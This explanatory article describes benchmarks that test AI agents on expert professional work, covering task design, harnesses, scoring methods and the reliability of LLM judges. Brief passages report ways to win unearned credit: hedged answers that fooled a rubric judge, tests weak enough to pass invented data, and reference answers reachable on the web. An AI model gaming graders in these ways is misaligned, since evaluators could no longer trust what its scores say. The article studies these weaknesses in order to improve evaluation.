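# Testing AI agents on expert professional work done at a computer

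## What does it mean to test an AI agent on professional work?

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it act on a computer. It can run programs, open and edit files, search the web and, in some versions, use a mouse and keyboard. Researchers measure how good agents are with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Most older benchmarks for language models consist of questions with short answers. Since 2025, several groups have built benchmarks from work that people do for a living, such as valuing a company, drafting a legal memo, simulating a plastic mold or compositing a film shot, and scored agents on what they produce.

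The four main tests appeared between 2025 and the middle of 2026. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, is built from the work of professionals in 44 occupations. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, October 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, consists of 240 projects, most of them from freelance marketplaces. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, January 2026), from Mercor, which runs a marketplace for expert talent, has 480 tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, June 2026), from a team led from the University of California, Berkeley, is the broadest, with more than a thousand tasks from 55 fields.

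### Model and harness

On its own, a language model takes in text, and often images, and produces text. The harness is the software that turns that text into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools, a note on the machine and folder in use, and the user's request. It sends the prompt to the model, which replies with either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured instruction such as a command to list the files in a folder. If the reply is a tool call, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until a reply contains no tool call.

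A single request can set off hundreds of tool calls, and the prompt grows with each one. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time (its context window), so Codex replaces the record with a shorter version once it passes a set length. This might matter in a job that runs for hours, because the shorter version has to keep the details the agent read early on and still needs.

The most general tool is the shell, where an agent can type commands to write and run code, convert files and start other programs. But much professional software is operated through menus and canvases instead of typed commands. For these programs, the harness sends the model a screenshot, the model replies with an action such as a click at a certain point, and the harness performs it. Sun and colleagues gave the agents in their main test 14 such desktop actions in addition to the usual tools, because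 their tasks involve programs such as DaVinci Resolve, for video, and Dorico, for musical scores.

The choice of tools alone can change an agent's score. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) varied only the interface, using the APEX-Agents tasks among others. With every model tested, agents with a shell outscored both kinds of agent without one. They also cost less to run than agents that had only ready-made application tools.

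The harness matters too. On the 152 public tasks of Agents' Last Exam, Claude Opus 4.7 earned full credit on 20.4% in the Cursor harness and 13.2% in the Claude Code harness. That is a difference of eleven tasks, and some of it may be luck. Still, a score belongs to a model and a harness together, so a headline that names only the model leaves out part of what the researchers tested. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also defines testing an agent as testing both. It distinguishes the agent's harness from the "evaluation harness", which starts the tasks and grades the results.

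### Producing a deliverable

A deliverable is the finished file or set of files that a task calls for, such as a spreadsheet, a contract or a 3D model. A short answer can be graded against a key, but a deliverable is harder to judge because someone else has to use it. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) argues, based on research into how people coordinate and hand over work, that a piece of work is complete only when the next person can inspect it and build on it. A correct figure with no record of where it came from fails that standard because a reviewer can't verify it.

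An agent's closing message is therefore poor evidence of what it did. In Anthropic's example, an agent that books flights may end by confirming the booking, but a grader has to check the airline's database, because the outcome is whether a reservation exists there.

Even a grader that checks the right output may check too little of it. Hua and colleagues examined a task from APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, in which the agent must write a script that uploads a list of users to a storage service. Six automatic tests confirm that the script runs and leaves a non-empty file in the correct location. None compares the uploaded rows with the original list, so a script that uploads invented users would pass. Of the 25 public tasks in the same part of the benchmark, 13 had this kind of gap, meaning that a deliverable could alter the source data and still pass every test. A pass on those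 tasks is therefore no evidence that the data was preserved, although the gap does not prove that any agent exploited it.

The line between answers and deliverables is not sharp. In APEX-Agents, 422 of the 480 tasks ask for a written message and only 58 for a new or edited file. One task asks for a company's price-to-earnings ratio to two decimal places. The agent has to take the share price from a valuation model and the earnings from a particular set of annual accounts, in a simulated workplace that holds well over a hundred files. The search and the chain of calculation make this professional work, even though the question looks like one from an exam. Still, the three agents that did best overall all did worse on the 58 tasks that required a file than on the rest.

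### Two ways to count success

A deliverable can be partly right, so there are two ways to summarize an agent's results. The full pass rate is the share of tasks on which the agent earns full credit. The mean score is the average score over all tasks, including partial credit.

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks, completes three perfectly and gets half credit on each of the other seven. Its full pass rate is 30%, and its mean score is (3 × 1 + 7 × 0.5)/10, or 65%. Another agent could earn 65% on every task and have the same mean score with a full pass rate of zero. Partial credit raises only the mean score, so the mean score is never lower than the full pass rate.

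Real results show the same kind of gap. The best of the eight agents that Vidgen and colleagues first tested, running Google's Gemini 3 Flash, had a full pass rate of 24.0% and a mean score of 39.5%. They rank agents by the full pass rate because, they say, their grading criteria include only essential requirements. They think the mean can be more informative for training a model because it rewards partial progress.

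The full pass rate is the score to use for a manager who intends to forward the file without opening it, while the mean score is more useful to someone who expects to finish the job by hand. Even then, a mean of 65% can leave more than 35% of the work to do. For example, a financial model with one wrong link near the top may take longer to repair than to rebuild. Mean scores from different benchmarks are also hard to compare, since each benchmark has its own rules for partial credit. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index avoid partial credit in their main results and report how often human graders judge the AI's deliverable to be at least as good as a professional's.

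### Why questions came to seem insufficient

Question tests are cheap to run and cover many subjects. MMLU, one of the best known, has around 16,000 questions on academic subjects, and a program can mark all of them. By late 2025, however, the hardest knowledge tests were nearing saturation, the point at which the best models score too high for a test to distinguish between them. Mazeika and colleagues noted that it was still unclear how these gains in scores translated into economic value.

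AI systems had won at board games, olympiad mathematics and competitive programming, yet Sun and colleagues saw surprisingly little effect on economic output. They call this AI's utility problem and blame it mostly on evaluation. Developers improve what benchmarks measure, as they did in computer vision after the image collection ImageNet appeared, and nobody had built comparable tests for finance, law or manufacturing.

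Patwardhan and colleagues explain the delay differently. Electricity, airplanes and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy because regulations, habits and procedures had to change first. Adoption rates and GDP growth are therefore lagging indicators, and direct tests of ability can give earlier evidence.

Both arguments favor testing agents on real work, but they lead to different expectations about a high score. Sun and colleagues hope that agents that master their benchmark will be ready for industrial use. If the delay lies mainly in institutions, agents could pass every task and the economic figures might still take years to change. The results from Sun and colleagues suggest that in mid-2026 agents' limited ability was at least part of the problem. Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, a set of about 100 command-line tasks, but earned full credit on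 only 24.0% of the public tasks in Agents' Last Exam.

### Which work counts as professional

People who build such benchmarks usually choose occupations using two US government resources. Federal agencies use the first, the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), to sort workers into occupations. It classifies workers by the work they perform, regardless of education or certification, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Standard Occupational Classification* page. The second, the Occupational Information Network (O\*NET), is a free database that the Department of Labor sponsors. O\*NET divides some of the 2018 SOC's 867 detailed occupations further, for a total of 1,016, and has detailed data on 923 of them. According to O\*NET OnLine's *O\*NET Overview*, the database holds more than 19,000 task statements, which are short descriptions of what people do in a job, such as preparing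 adjusting journal entries in accounting.

Patwardhan and colleagues used these resources to look for the five mainly digital occupations with the largest total pay in each of the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. A language model classified the occupations' O\*NET tasks as digital or non-digital. An occupation counted as mainly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, after weighting for relevance, importance and frequency. This produced 44 occupations whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

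Sun and colleagues chose fields by the kind of work instead. They had a language model screen all 1,016 O\*NET entries for work whose main output a person can produce at a computer, which left 117 SOC codes. They grouped these into 51 fields by method and product, then added four fields for newer kinds of work missing from the government lists.

Mazeika and colleagues tried O\*NET but found it a poor fit for freelancing because it describes long-term occupations. They used the categories of Upwork, an online freelance marketplace, instead. Their finished set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories.

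These choices affect every claim about breadth. Sun and colleagues count all 55 fields as covered by Agents' Last Exam, 16 by GDPval and 14 by the Remote Labor Index. But they defined the 55 fields themselves and collected tasks to cover them. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) measures breadth more independently, by mapping 43 earlier agent benchmarks onto O\*NET. None of these was broader than GDPval, which touched 47.8% of the work categories and 58.5% of the skill categories.

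The same study found that benchmark tasks across the field cluster in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Management made up 1.4% of the tasks and law 0.3%, although about 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital. Wang and colleagues attribute this imbalance to researchers favoring work that is easy to specify and check.

### Realism, breadth and checkable grading

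That convenience is part of a wider trade-off. Sun and colleagues say a benchmark of professional work should have realistic tasks, cover many occupations, and be graded in a way that someone else can check against definite evidence. They argue that earlier benchmarks tended to give up one of these aims to achieve the others. Real work comes in awkward formats and depends on context that outsiders lack. Each added occupation needs its own experts, software and quality standards. Making a task easier to grade usually requires its author to decide more in advance.

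The Remote Labor Index shows how putting realism first makes a test harder to grade. Its projects are mostly past freelance work, and people judge every deliverable by hand because Mazeika and colleagues found that itemized criteria often missed what made a design acceptable to a client. They still had to leave out work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a site's search ranking, and projects that require talking to someone. GDPval also relies on human graders, experts who needed more than an hour per comparison on average, and its tasks exclude proprietary software, conversation with colleagues and much of the unwritten knowledge that jobs depend on. Vidgen and colleagues covered only three professions, which let them have teams of experts act out whole client projects, with emails and drafts, over five to ten days before writing any tasks.

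Agents' Last Exam aims at all three, using projects that experts have already finished and grading with software instead of people. Software grading rules out some tasks. Sun and colleagues give "Design an RPG game with monsters" as an example of an unsuitable task, because a program has nothing definite to check. They prefer to ask the agent to rebuild a particular existing game, so that a script can compare the maps, characters and gameplay with the original. Rebuilding a game is demanding and a fair test of skill with the software, but it doesn't require the design decisions that a studio is usually paying a game designer to make.

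## How does an expert's finished project become a test?

Agents' Last Exam started as a map of the work that people do at computers. Experts then supplied projects to cover that work, and engineers turned the projects into programs that set up a machine for an agent and score what the agent produces.

### Mapping the fields

Sun and colleagues screened the O\*NET occupations with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. They gave it each occupation's description, task statements, typical activities and examples of the technology involved. The model judged whether the work produces computer-based output, needs expert knowledge and ends in something a grader can check objectively.

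The requirement for a checkable output shaped the list of 55 fields before anyone had submitted a project, so an occupation whose main product is, for example, a well-run team had little chance of being included. The claim that the benchmark covers all 55 fields therefore refers to a list that already favored checkable work.

A language model also helped group the 117 remaining SOC codes into subfields, and experts reviewed the doubtful cases. A code could go into more than one subfield if the job included separate kinds of work. For the four subfields missing from the government lists, Sun and colleagues drew on planning documents from US science agencies. They sorted all 55 subfields into 13 domains, such as engineering, law and visual media. But experts joined the process after GPT-4o mini had made the first cut, and there was no obvious step for restoring an occupation it had wrongly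 rejected.

For each subfield, the team also summarized how work passes from one person to the next. In manufacturing, planners choose the machines, programmers write the instructions that move the cutting tools, and quality engineers inspect the first parts. If the inspection record shows that a part is out of tolerance, the job may go back to an earlier step. Sun and colleagues used these summaries to check that tasks had realistic inputs and the kind of deliverable practitioners hand over.

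### The admission rules

A project has to be representative, complex and verifiable.

A representative task has to match professional practice, including the choice of software. Sun and colleagues expect a task that turns a 2D blueprint into a 3D model to use SolidWorks or Rhino instead of AutoCAD. But in a talk transcribed in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), the lead authors Yiyou Sun and Xinyang Han said that an agent may use any method that gets the right output. (Snorkel AI is a data company that helped to fund the benchmark.) Agents passed some biology tasks by reading the underlying files from the command line instead of using the 3D brain viewer. There are exceptions. One music task requires a screenshot of the finished score in notation software, and an agent scores zero if it leaves this out.

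The rule on complexity excludes single actions, such as applying a color filter in DaVinci Resolve. Moving a running cheetah into another race video qualifies as a workflow because the editor has to track the animal's motion, cut out its outline frame by frame, place it in the new footage and match the colors, and each step depends on the others.

According to Snorkel AI's announcement of *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), tasks should require days of expert work, but some seem to require much less. In one sample task on Snorkel AI's page for the benchmark, the agent must reconstruct Apple's 2024 financial statement from its published filings. In practice, this means finding the balance sheet in the annual report and copying its figures into a structured file, which would probably take a trained accountant an hour or two.

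Sun and colleagues prefer a rebuilt game to a new design because a rebuilt game can be verified. In their example, the agent reproduces the game mota.exe in the game-making program RPG Maker XP, and a script gives both versions the same player inputs and compares them.

A verifiable task can have more than one right answer. When a numerical answer can reasonably vary, the expert sets a range, and any answer within it earns full credit. Many cutting paths for a machine tool can also produce the same part. Sun and Han explained that the grader for such a task checks that the tool doesn't collide with anything and that the finished shape matches the reference.

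### Five gates

An advisory committee recruits specialists who use complex software in their daily work. These experts upload past projects that took them days or weeks, and they don't have to write code. AI tools on the submission site help them complete five items: a description of the task, the input files, the software, the expected deliverable and a way to evaluate it.

Proposals then go through a first review modeled on that of an academic conference. An AI-assisted pass filters out weak proposals, and human engineers review the rest. Verdicts range from major revision to strong accept, and anything that needs revision goes back to the expert. Sun and Han's team renamed "reject" as "major revision" to avoid discouraging contributors, so the published verdicts are a poor guide to how many proposals were unusable.

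Engineers then turn each accepted proposal into a program, install the software, write the scoring code and do a trial run. If they find a gap in the task's logic or a missing file, the system emails the expert.

Each task must finally pass a review by a committee of experts, who check that the reference output is correct, that the scoring limits are neither too narrow nor too loose, and that the agent has enough information to reach the answer. Once a task is in the benchmark, the team runs leading agents on it to gauge its difficulty before release.

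When Sun and colleagues published their paper, 1,490 task instances had entered this process. Of these, 323 were still awaiting final review and 1,167 were finished, 150 of them public and 1,017 private.

The number of different procedures these instances represent is less clear. Sun and colleagues split the 1,490 instances into 960 outside submissions and 530 that they commissioned, but they also give 960 as the number of task workflows. They don't explain the match, which could be a coincidence. It could also mean that each outside submission counts as one workflow and that the commissioned instances are further cases of the same workflows. Sun and colleagues also say that every task comes from a real project that a practitioner completed, but it isn't clear how the commissioned instances, more than a third of the total, fit that description.

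### What the agent receives

Each task workflow is a Python program with three functions. One defines the task and the hardware it needs, one puts a virtual machine into a fixed starting state, and one scores the files the agent leaves behind. These virtual machines are simulated computers that run on Google's cloud servers. Most have four processors and 16 gigabytes of memory, and tasks such as 3D rendering also get a graphics processor. One program can cover many instances of a task. For example, the workflow for machine-tool instructions has 18, each with a different workpiece.

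The machine has four folders. The table shows what each holds in general and in one manufacturing task, where the agent simulates how molten plastic fills a four-cavity mold, cools and warps.

| Folder | Contents | Agent's access | In the mold task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Files to work from | Read only | A simulation project, the process settings and a blank results template |
| Software | Installed programs | Can run them | Moldex3D, a molding simulator |
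| Output | The deliverable | Can write here and nowhere else | A results file with pressures, forces, times, volume and weight |
| Reference | The expert's correct result | None | Values from a reference simulation |

The agent also gets the task description and a few details such as file locations. It has up to five hours. If it runs out of time, the scoring program grades whatever is in the output folder.

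The mold task is real engineering work but only part of a job. Sun and Han described the manufacturers' procedure as a chain. An engineer turns a blueprint into a 3D model, simulates the molding of a plastic iPhone shell to predict where it may fail, and then generates the paths for the cutting tools. In the benchmark, the simulation and the cutting paths are separate workflows. An agent starts the simulation with the geometry already divided into a mesh, the settings chosen, and a template that lists every number it has to report. Unlike an engineer in the factory, it can't ruin the simulation through an earlier mistake in the 3D model. Splitting the chain makes each part easier to grade and shows more clearly where an agent fails, but success on both workflows wouldn't establish that an agent could do the whole job.

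The locked reference folder stops an agent from copying the answer off the machine, but some answers exist elsewhere. Sun and colleagues allow public papers, datasets and standards to supply a task's input files, labels and even reference outputs. One radiology task uses nine chest X-rays from a collection of the US National Institutes of Health. An agent with web access might find the published labels for such images, or its model might have seen them in training. The team does restrict its own copies. According to Berkeley RDI's *Agents Last Exam* data page, anyone who wants the reference outputs needs manual approval and must agree not to train models on them. (RDI is the Berkeley center that leads the project.)

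### Work that can't become a task

Snorkel AI tells contributors that open-ended work with unlimited valid outputs is unsuitable. As with the rebuilt game, tasks in creative software therefore tend to leave the creative decisions to someone other than the agent. In one film task, the agent must replace the green screen behind a bird with sky, matching the composition in a reference frame. A compositor on a real production might have to propose the composition and defend it to a director.

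The tests also leave out negotiation, because the agent works alone on its machine and has nobody to bargain with or persuade. Even in one public task where the agent acts as a company's HR and IT assistant, the employees' messages are already in a file, and the agent writes all its replies to another file. Those messages are fixed, so a confusing reply can't annoy anyone or lead to a different question.

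Unclear briefs fail the final review, where experts confirm that the task includes enough information to reach the reference output. This is fair, because an agent shouldn't be marked wrong for failing to guess an unstated preference. But professionals often get vague requests, and part of their skill is knowing what to ask. Clients also change their minds halfway through a job, while the instructions in Agents' Last Exam stay the same from start to finish.

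More generally, these difficulties disappear because an expert who submits a finished project already knows how it turned out, including which data mattered and what the client finally accepted. The expert's description therefore tends to be clearer than the request that started the work. Abandoned projects, and those that ended in a dispute over what the client had wanted, have no agreed result to use as a reference.

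These omissions affect low and high scores differently. An agent that can't finish a job with a complete brief and all the files in one folder is unlikely to manage the same job with a vague brief and files scattered across a company. Low scores are therefore fairly strong evidence against readiness, if the scoring is sound. High scores would not show whether the agent could handle the parts of the job that the expert had already settled. Requiring a strict match to a reference can also underrate an agent, since a client might have accepted a different result.

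### Who contributes the projects

Sun and colleagues say their advisory committee consists of leading industry professionals and expert practitioners. Of its 15 members, 13 work at universities or research institutes. The other two are from HubSpot, which sells marketing software, and nTop, which makes engineering design software. Universities also make up 76 of the contributors' 118 listed affiliations. The other affiliations include Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, AstraZeneca and Adobe, but academics probably had a large influence on the pool.

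The affiliations are indirect evidence. They don't show how many tasks each person supplied, many contributors call themselves independent, and a practicing doctor can have a university affiliation. Still, the names of the 38 hardest public tasks support the same conclusion. These tasks include calculating how silicon absorbs light, running a statistical simulation study and rebuilding a well-known data series from academic finance. People are paid for such work, but a lot of it is research.

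The rewards may be part of the explanation. Snorkel AI offers co-authorship of the research paper to contributors whose tasks join the benchmark, plus monetary awards for high-impact contributions from a fund of more than $100,000. If the team divided $100,000 equally among the 960 outside submissions, each would earn about $104. A corporate lawyer has little reason to prepare a task for that sum, but a doctoral student can put the publication on a résumé. The Center for AI Safety's *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam*, a call for questions for an earlier test, also offered co-authorship. That reward may suit academic questions better than a survey of commercial work.

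Confidentiality probably adds to the imbalance. A consultant's best example of a difficult project may belong to a client, whereas a scientist can often share data from a published study. The private pool helps somewhat; Snorkel AI notes that many tasks involve private data or licensed software and stay in that pool. But someone with the right to share the files still has to agree first.

The tasks can still be hard and useful, but the share from each field reflects who was willing and able to contribute, as well as how much work people do in that field.

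### Economic weight

Sun and colleagues describe their tasks as economically valuable, but they don't rank fields by economic size or weight scores by pay, employment or output. Each public task counts once in the overall full pass rate. For results by field, they average the instances of each workflow and then the workflows of each field. One group of 55 public tasks has one task per subfield, so accounting counts as much there as precision agriculture, although far more people work in accounting. A full pass rate of 24% therefore doesn't mean that agents can do 24% of computer work, by value or by hours.

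A benchmark that includes all fields and treats them equally reveals weaknesses in areas such as management and law, which Wang and colleagues found other benchmarks neglect. Weighting by pay could hide those weaknesses if a few large occupations dominated the average.

Researchers can also choose tasks by what workers want. *JobBench* (2026) uses workflows that experts rate as high priorities to hand over to an agent, and it criticizes benchmarks built around economic value for framing agents as replacements for workers. This approach is better suited to deciding which tools to build for people, but it wouldn't measure how much paid work agents could take over, since workers may want to keep tasks that agents do well.

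To get an economic estimate, a reader could reweight the results of Agents' Last Exam by each field's total pay. But the benchmark has about 150 public tasks across 55 subfields, or fewer than three per subfield on average, so one lucky pass in a large field could shift the estimate noticeably.

### Commercial interests

Snorkel AI helped fund the project, as did UniPat AI and the Tianqiao & Chrissy Chen Institute. Two Snorkel AI employees are also on the paper's organizing team. On its website, the company sells "expert-curated datasets for frontier AI" and promotes Agents' Last Exam as a featured benchmark in the same menu.

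Sun and Han described how a benchmark can create demand for training data. Once a test becomes established, AI companies collect data to improve their scores on it and then announce the results. If agents do badly on expert work in law or manufacturing, their developers have a reason to buy data from experts in those fields. Sun and Han think this cycle can speed up progress, and they may well be right. But it also gives data sellers an interest in benchmarks on which agents do badly.

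Similar questions arise about Mercor, the talent marketplace behind APEX-Agents, and Scale AI, the data company that helped build the Remote Labor Index. OpenAI is in a different position with GDPval because it sells some of the models the benchmark compares and benefits when they score well.

These interests don't show that any score is wrong. In Agents' Last Exam, code does most of the grading, and outsiders with the necessary software and access to the reference outputs can rerun the public tasks. The choice of tasks is harder to audit because 1,017 of the 1,167 finished instances are private. In its announcement, Snorkel AI called the first results "a reality check" on forecasts that agents will soon outperform people at almost all jobs, but cautioned that the benchmark measures task completion and doesn't directly forecast the labor market.

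## How can software grade a spreadsheet, a 3D model or a film clip?

Each workflow in Agents' Last Exam has its own scoring program, which returns a number from 0 to 1. The program's author decides which features of the deliverable to compare with the reference output and how to turn those comparisons into a score.

### What the program compares

Sun and colleagues describe seven kinds of comparison, and most workflows combine at least two. Two of the seven need an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's work.

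| Deliverable | How the program checks it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Short exact answer | Tests whether the text, or a digital fingerprint of it, is identical | A secret string recovered from a locked program |
| Numbers in a table | Compares each field with a listed value and a permitted error | Figures from a company's annual report |
| 3D shape | Measures distances between two surfaces | A machined part |
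| Game or simulation | Replays it with fixed inputs and compares the resulting state | A building's energy simulation |
| Image | Shows it to an LLM judge beside a reference image | Screenshots of a rebuilt game |
| Written report | Has an LLM judge apply a rubric, a list of specific criteria | The summary in a stock analysis |
| Program | Runs it on hidden tests | A data pipeline |

For a spreadsheet, the program usually checks a list of cells. In the mold simulation, for example, each reported number must be within 1% of the reference value. But an agent can also damage cells it had no reason to touch. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studied another benchmark, SpreadsheetBench v2, whose checker looks for both wrong values and unwanted changes. In the median task, it compares 142 target cells with the reference and checks that 6,374 others are unchanged.

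Software grades a film clip with several indirect measurements. In the task with the bird and the green screen, the program samples frames from the agent's video and checks that the bird is still intact. It then measures how closely the outlines in each frame overlap those in the reference, both across the whole picture and around the bird. An LLM judge must also confirm that the agent removed the green background, so submitting the original clip scores zero. These checks should catch a bird in the wrong place, but they could miss a flicker between the sampled frames.

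### From comparisons to a score

Agents' Last Exam most often combines its checks by gate-and-score. A gate is a condition that the deliverable must meet to earn any credit. If the deliverable passes, the program measures its quality, for example by taking a weighted sum of several measurements, averaging the answers to a checklist, or scoring each file in a folder against its counterpart and taking the mean. Some tasks also give credit for milestones, such as downloading a required file, even if the agent fails later.

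The machining workflow shows how this works. The agent writes toolpaths, the instructions that move a cutting tool around a block of material. The grader first uses PowerMill, a program for planning such paths, to check for collisions. If the tool hits something it shouldn't, the score is zero, however good the shape might have been. Otherwise the grader simulates the cutting and compares the resulting surface with the reference at 10,000 sample points:

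score = 0.70 × (share of points within 0.3 mm) + 0.30 × (share of points within 2.0 mm)

If 80% of the sampled points are within 0.3 mm and 95% are within 2.0 mm, the score is 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.95, or 0.845. Points within 0.3 mm count in both shares, so they earn full credit. The 15% of points between 0.3 and 2.0 mm earn 30% credit, and the remaining 5% earn none. This is good work, but a full pass requires every sampled point to be within 0.3 mm.

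The formula weights all parts of the surface equally, though a machinist wouldn't. If an agent left out a small bolt hole and this put 1% of the points more than 2 mm off, the part would score 0.99 but might be useless. It would count as a failure in the full pass rate but would barely change the mean score.

Experts also use judgment when they choose the weights, which code then applies consistently. In the orchestral transcription task, pitch and rhythm are worth 30% each, dynamics 20%, and instrument assignment and page layout 10% each. A conductor might reasonably object that instrument assignment should count for more than 10%, because it covers errors such as giving the oboe's melody to the trombone.

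### Reasons to avoid LLM judges

Sun and colleagues reject or redesign any task that could be graded only by asking a model whether the result looks correct. Their reasons are that model judges change between versions, are too lenient near the pass mark, and cost money to rerun.

The evidence for the first concern is strong. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of three open models score the same research proposals. When Mistral-Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1, it gave 93% of the proposals one identical score, and 59% of the top-ranked 30% changed. With the other two models, 37% and 39% of the top group changed. Mistral-Small 3.2 still wrote specific comments on each proposal, so someone reading only those might have missed the problem. These are fairly small models, and they were scoring proposals instead of finished work, but changes that large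 would be a serious problem for a benchmark.

Zhang and Yang suggest testing a new judge with about 200 calls on items of known quality before relying on it. A benchmark team can also keep using the old version, although *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that even a fixed version can give different verdicts in identical runs. Switching to another company's model can have a larger effect. Han and Kim's *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) had five judges compare replies from nine chat systems. The judges' rankings correlated with the human ranking at between 0.17 and 0.89, where 1 means the same order.

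On softness, Sun and colleagues say that general questions about quality can't separate nearly correct work from correct work, which is where a benchmark most needs to distinguish between agents. The problem depends partly on the judge. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested whether 16 judges changed their verdicts when two answers swapped places. On a harder set of comparisons, three judges changed their verdicts at least 2.4 times as often as on the easier set, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro became more consistent. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, also found that an answer's position or length influenced stronger judges less, but still influenced them.

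Spreadsheets seem hard to grade, even for a strong model with a rubric. Hasanbeig and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol grade 312 workbooks in which fewer than 80% of the target cells matched the reference. It passed 42.6% of them using a simple rubric it had written, and 29.5% using a rubric refined by testing it on an attempted solution. A cell-by-cell comparison would have rejected all of these workbooks, most of which weren't near misses.

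Cost is the weakest of the three reasons. *ProfBench* (2025), which uses expert rubrics in chemistry, physics, consulting and finance, costs about $12 to run in full. Running a leading agent on a single Agents' Last Exam task costs $3 to $10 on average, so a few judge calls would add little to that.

A better argument for grading with code is that outsiders can repeat the grade. For 88.5% of the workflows, the scoring code runs outside the task's virtual machine, on files the agent has left. For the rest, it needs software on the machine, such as a design program. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) tested the graders on 108 public tasks and got the same verdict each time it repeated a grade on the same output. But 11 of the graders couldn't run offline. With the others, regrading the saved output turned two to nine of each agent's 15 to 24 recorded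 passes into failures. Since the code is consistent, the cause is presumably something outside it, such as a missing file or a different software setup.

### Narrowing the judge's questions

Sun and colleagues searched the scoring programs for their published workflows for calls to an LLM judge. They found that 93.2% of the workflows use only code for scoring and 6.8% use a judge, mostly for images, animation and other visual work.

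In these workflows, the judge answers only yes-or-no questions that the task's author wrote about particular images, and code combines the answers. For the rebuilt game, one gate question is whether an orange, sun-like circle appears in the top-left corner of the window, which identifies the program as RPG Maker XP. The judge also checks whether the map layout and the player's status match the original. A person could easily check the judge's answers by looking at the same screenshots.

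Some of the other questions are much less precise. For a simplified 3D model, the judge must determine whether the main silhouettes are preserved "well enough to pass". The answer is yes or no, but the judge still sets the pass mark. Narrowing the question to silhouettes removes some, but not all, of the subjectivity that Sun and colleagues object to.

Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, the page for the revised benchmark, describes the graders as deterministic and "not LLM-as-a-judge". But one of the sample tasks is a video storyboard graded partly on continuity, which ordinary code could probably assess only by checking something simpler, such as the order of the shots.

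### Where LLM judges do better

A benchmark that avoids LLM judges has to leave out or simplify a lot of written work. Code can check the total in a legal bill but not whether a memo deals properly with the other side's best argument. For written work like the memo, results with expert rubrics are more encouraging than those from chat comparisons.

In *PRBench* (2025), experts and LLM judges decided whether answers to 101 tasks in law and finance met each criterion in a rubric. The better judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, with a kappa of about 0.60 compared with 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In *FinResearchBench II* (2026), the majority verdict of three models matched that of three experienced financial analysts on 90.4% of 4,052 rubric items. In *LexRubric* (2026), a judge agreed with legal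 experts on only 79.4% of items, but changing the judge had little effect on the ranking of the models being graded.

Equal agreement doesn't show that either the judge or the people are right. A kappa of 0.59 means that qualified people often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion, so the grades of a judge that closely matches them will be uncertain in the same cases.

Rubrics probably account for much of the judges' success. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), the correlation between an LLM judge's grades and an expert's was 0.204 without a rubric and 0.627 with one. Someone without financial expertise wrote the scoring prompt, so a better prompt might have narrowed the gap. Even with the rubric, the judge did much worse than the human graders, whose scores had a correlation of 0.965 with the lead expert's.

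Benchmark teams can reduce other weaknesses in judges. *ProfBench* describes ways to limit favoritism toward particular companies' models, which reduced the bias to at most 1% across three models. Mercor (2026) retrained the judge for APEX-Agents after hedged answers had earned undeserved credit under its rubrics.

A benchmark can also combine code with an LLM judge. *Claw-Eval-Live* (2026) first uses code to check the numbers and any required changes to records, then uses an LLM judge only for what remains, such as whether a report is complete and well organized. For a business report, this seems better than either method alone, because persuasive writing can't make up for a wrong figure and organization can be graded without reducing it to exact values.

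### One reference, many good answers

Comparing work with one expert's result can penalize reasonable alternatives. Sun and Han said in the talk published by Snorkel AI that they use numerical ranges, rules that any valid toolpath can satisfy, and a pool of acceptable answers for tasks with several distinct solutions. All three methods depend on the task's author anticipating the alternatives.

Hasanbeig and colleagues look for alternatives by collecting independent attempts from different models and comparing them with the rubric. If most of the attempts fail the same criterion, the criterion may be unfair or the reference may be wrong. AI reviewers audited 19 tasks where these comparisons had led to rubric changes and found errors in the reference itself on 11. The attempts had already exposed a possible problem in these tasks, so this isn't an error rate for the whole benchmark. It does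 suggest that a benchmark team should investigate when several strong agents give the same answer and it differs from the answer key. The method also carries a risk, since some of the revised rubrics accepted a mistake that all the models had made.

The experts' final review in Agents' Last Exam should catch some bad references, but it happens before anyone has seen the full range of agents' answers. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, recommends classifying each departure from the expert's answer before counting it as an error. This would take too long for every run, but a team could do it for a sample of failures, particularly on tasks that no agent has passed.

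Professionals may not do well on a rubric either. In *FinProBench* (2026), deliverables by human finance experts averaged only 73.7 on the benchmark's rubrics. The LLM judges agreed well with one another (kappa of 0.76), so inconsistent grading probably wasn't the main reason. Either the experts' work had real gaps or the rubrics required things that competent professionals leave out. A benchmark that treats its reference output as perfect can't reveal such problems, because the reference gets full marks by definition.

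### Nearly finished work that scores zero

A gate can remove all credit for hours of good work. For example, the screenshot rule in the music task applies even when the musical score is flawless, although a client who wanted the music might never ask for a screenshot.

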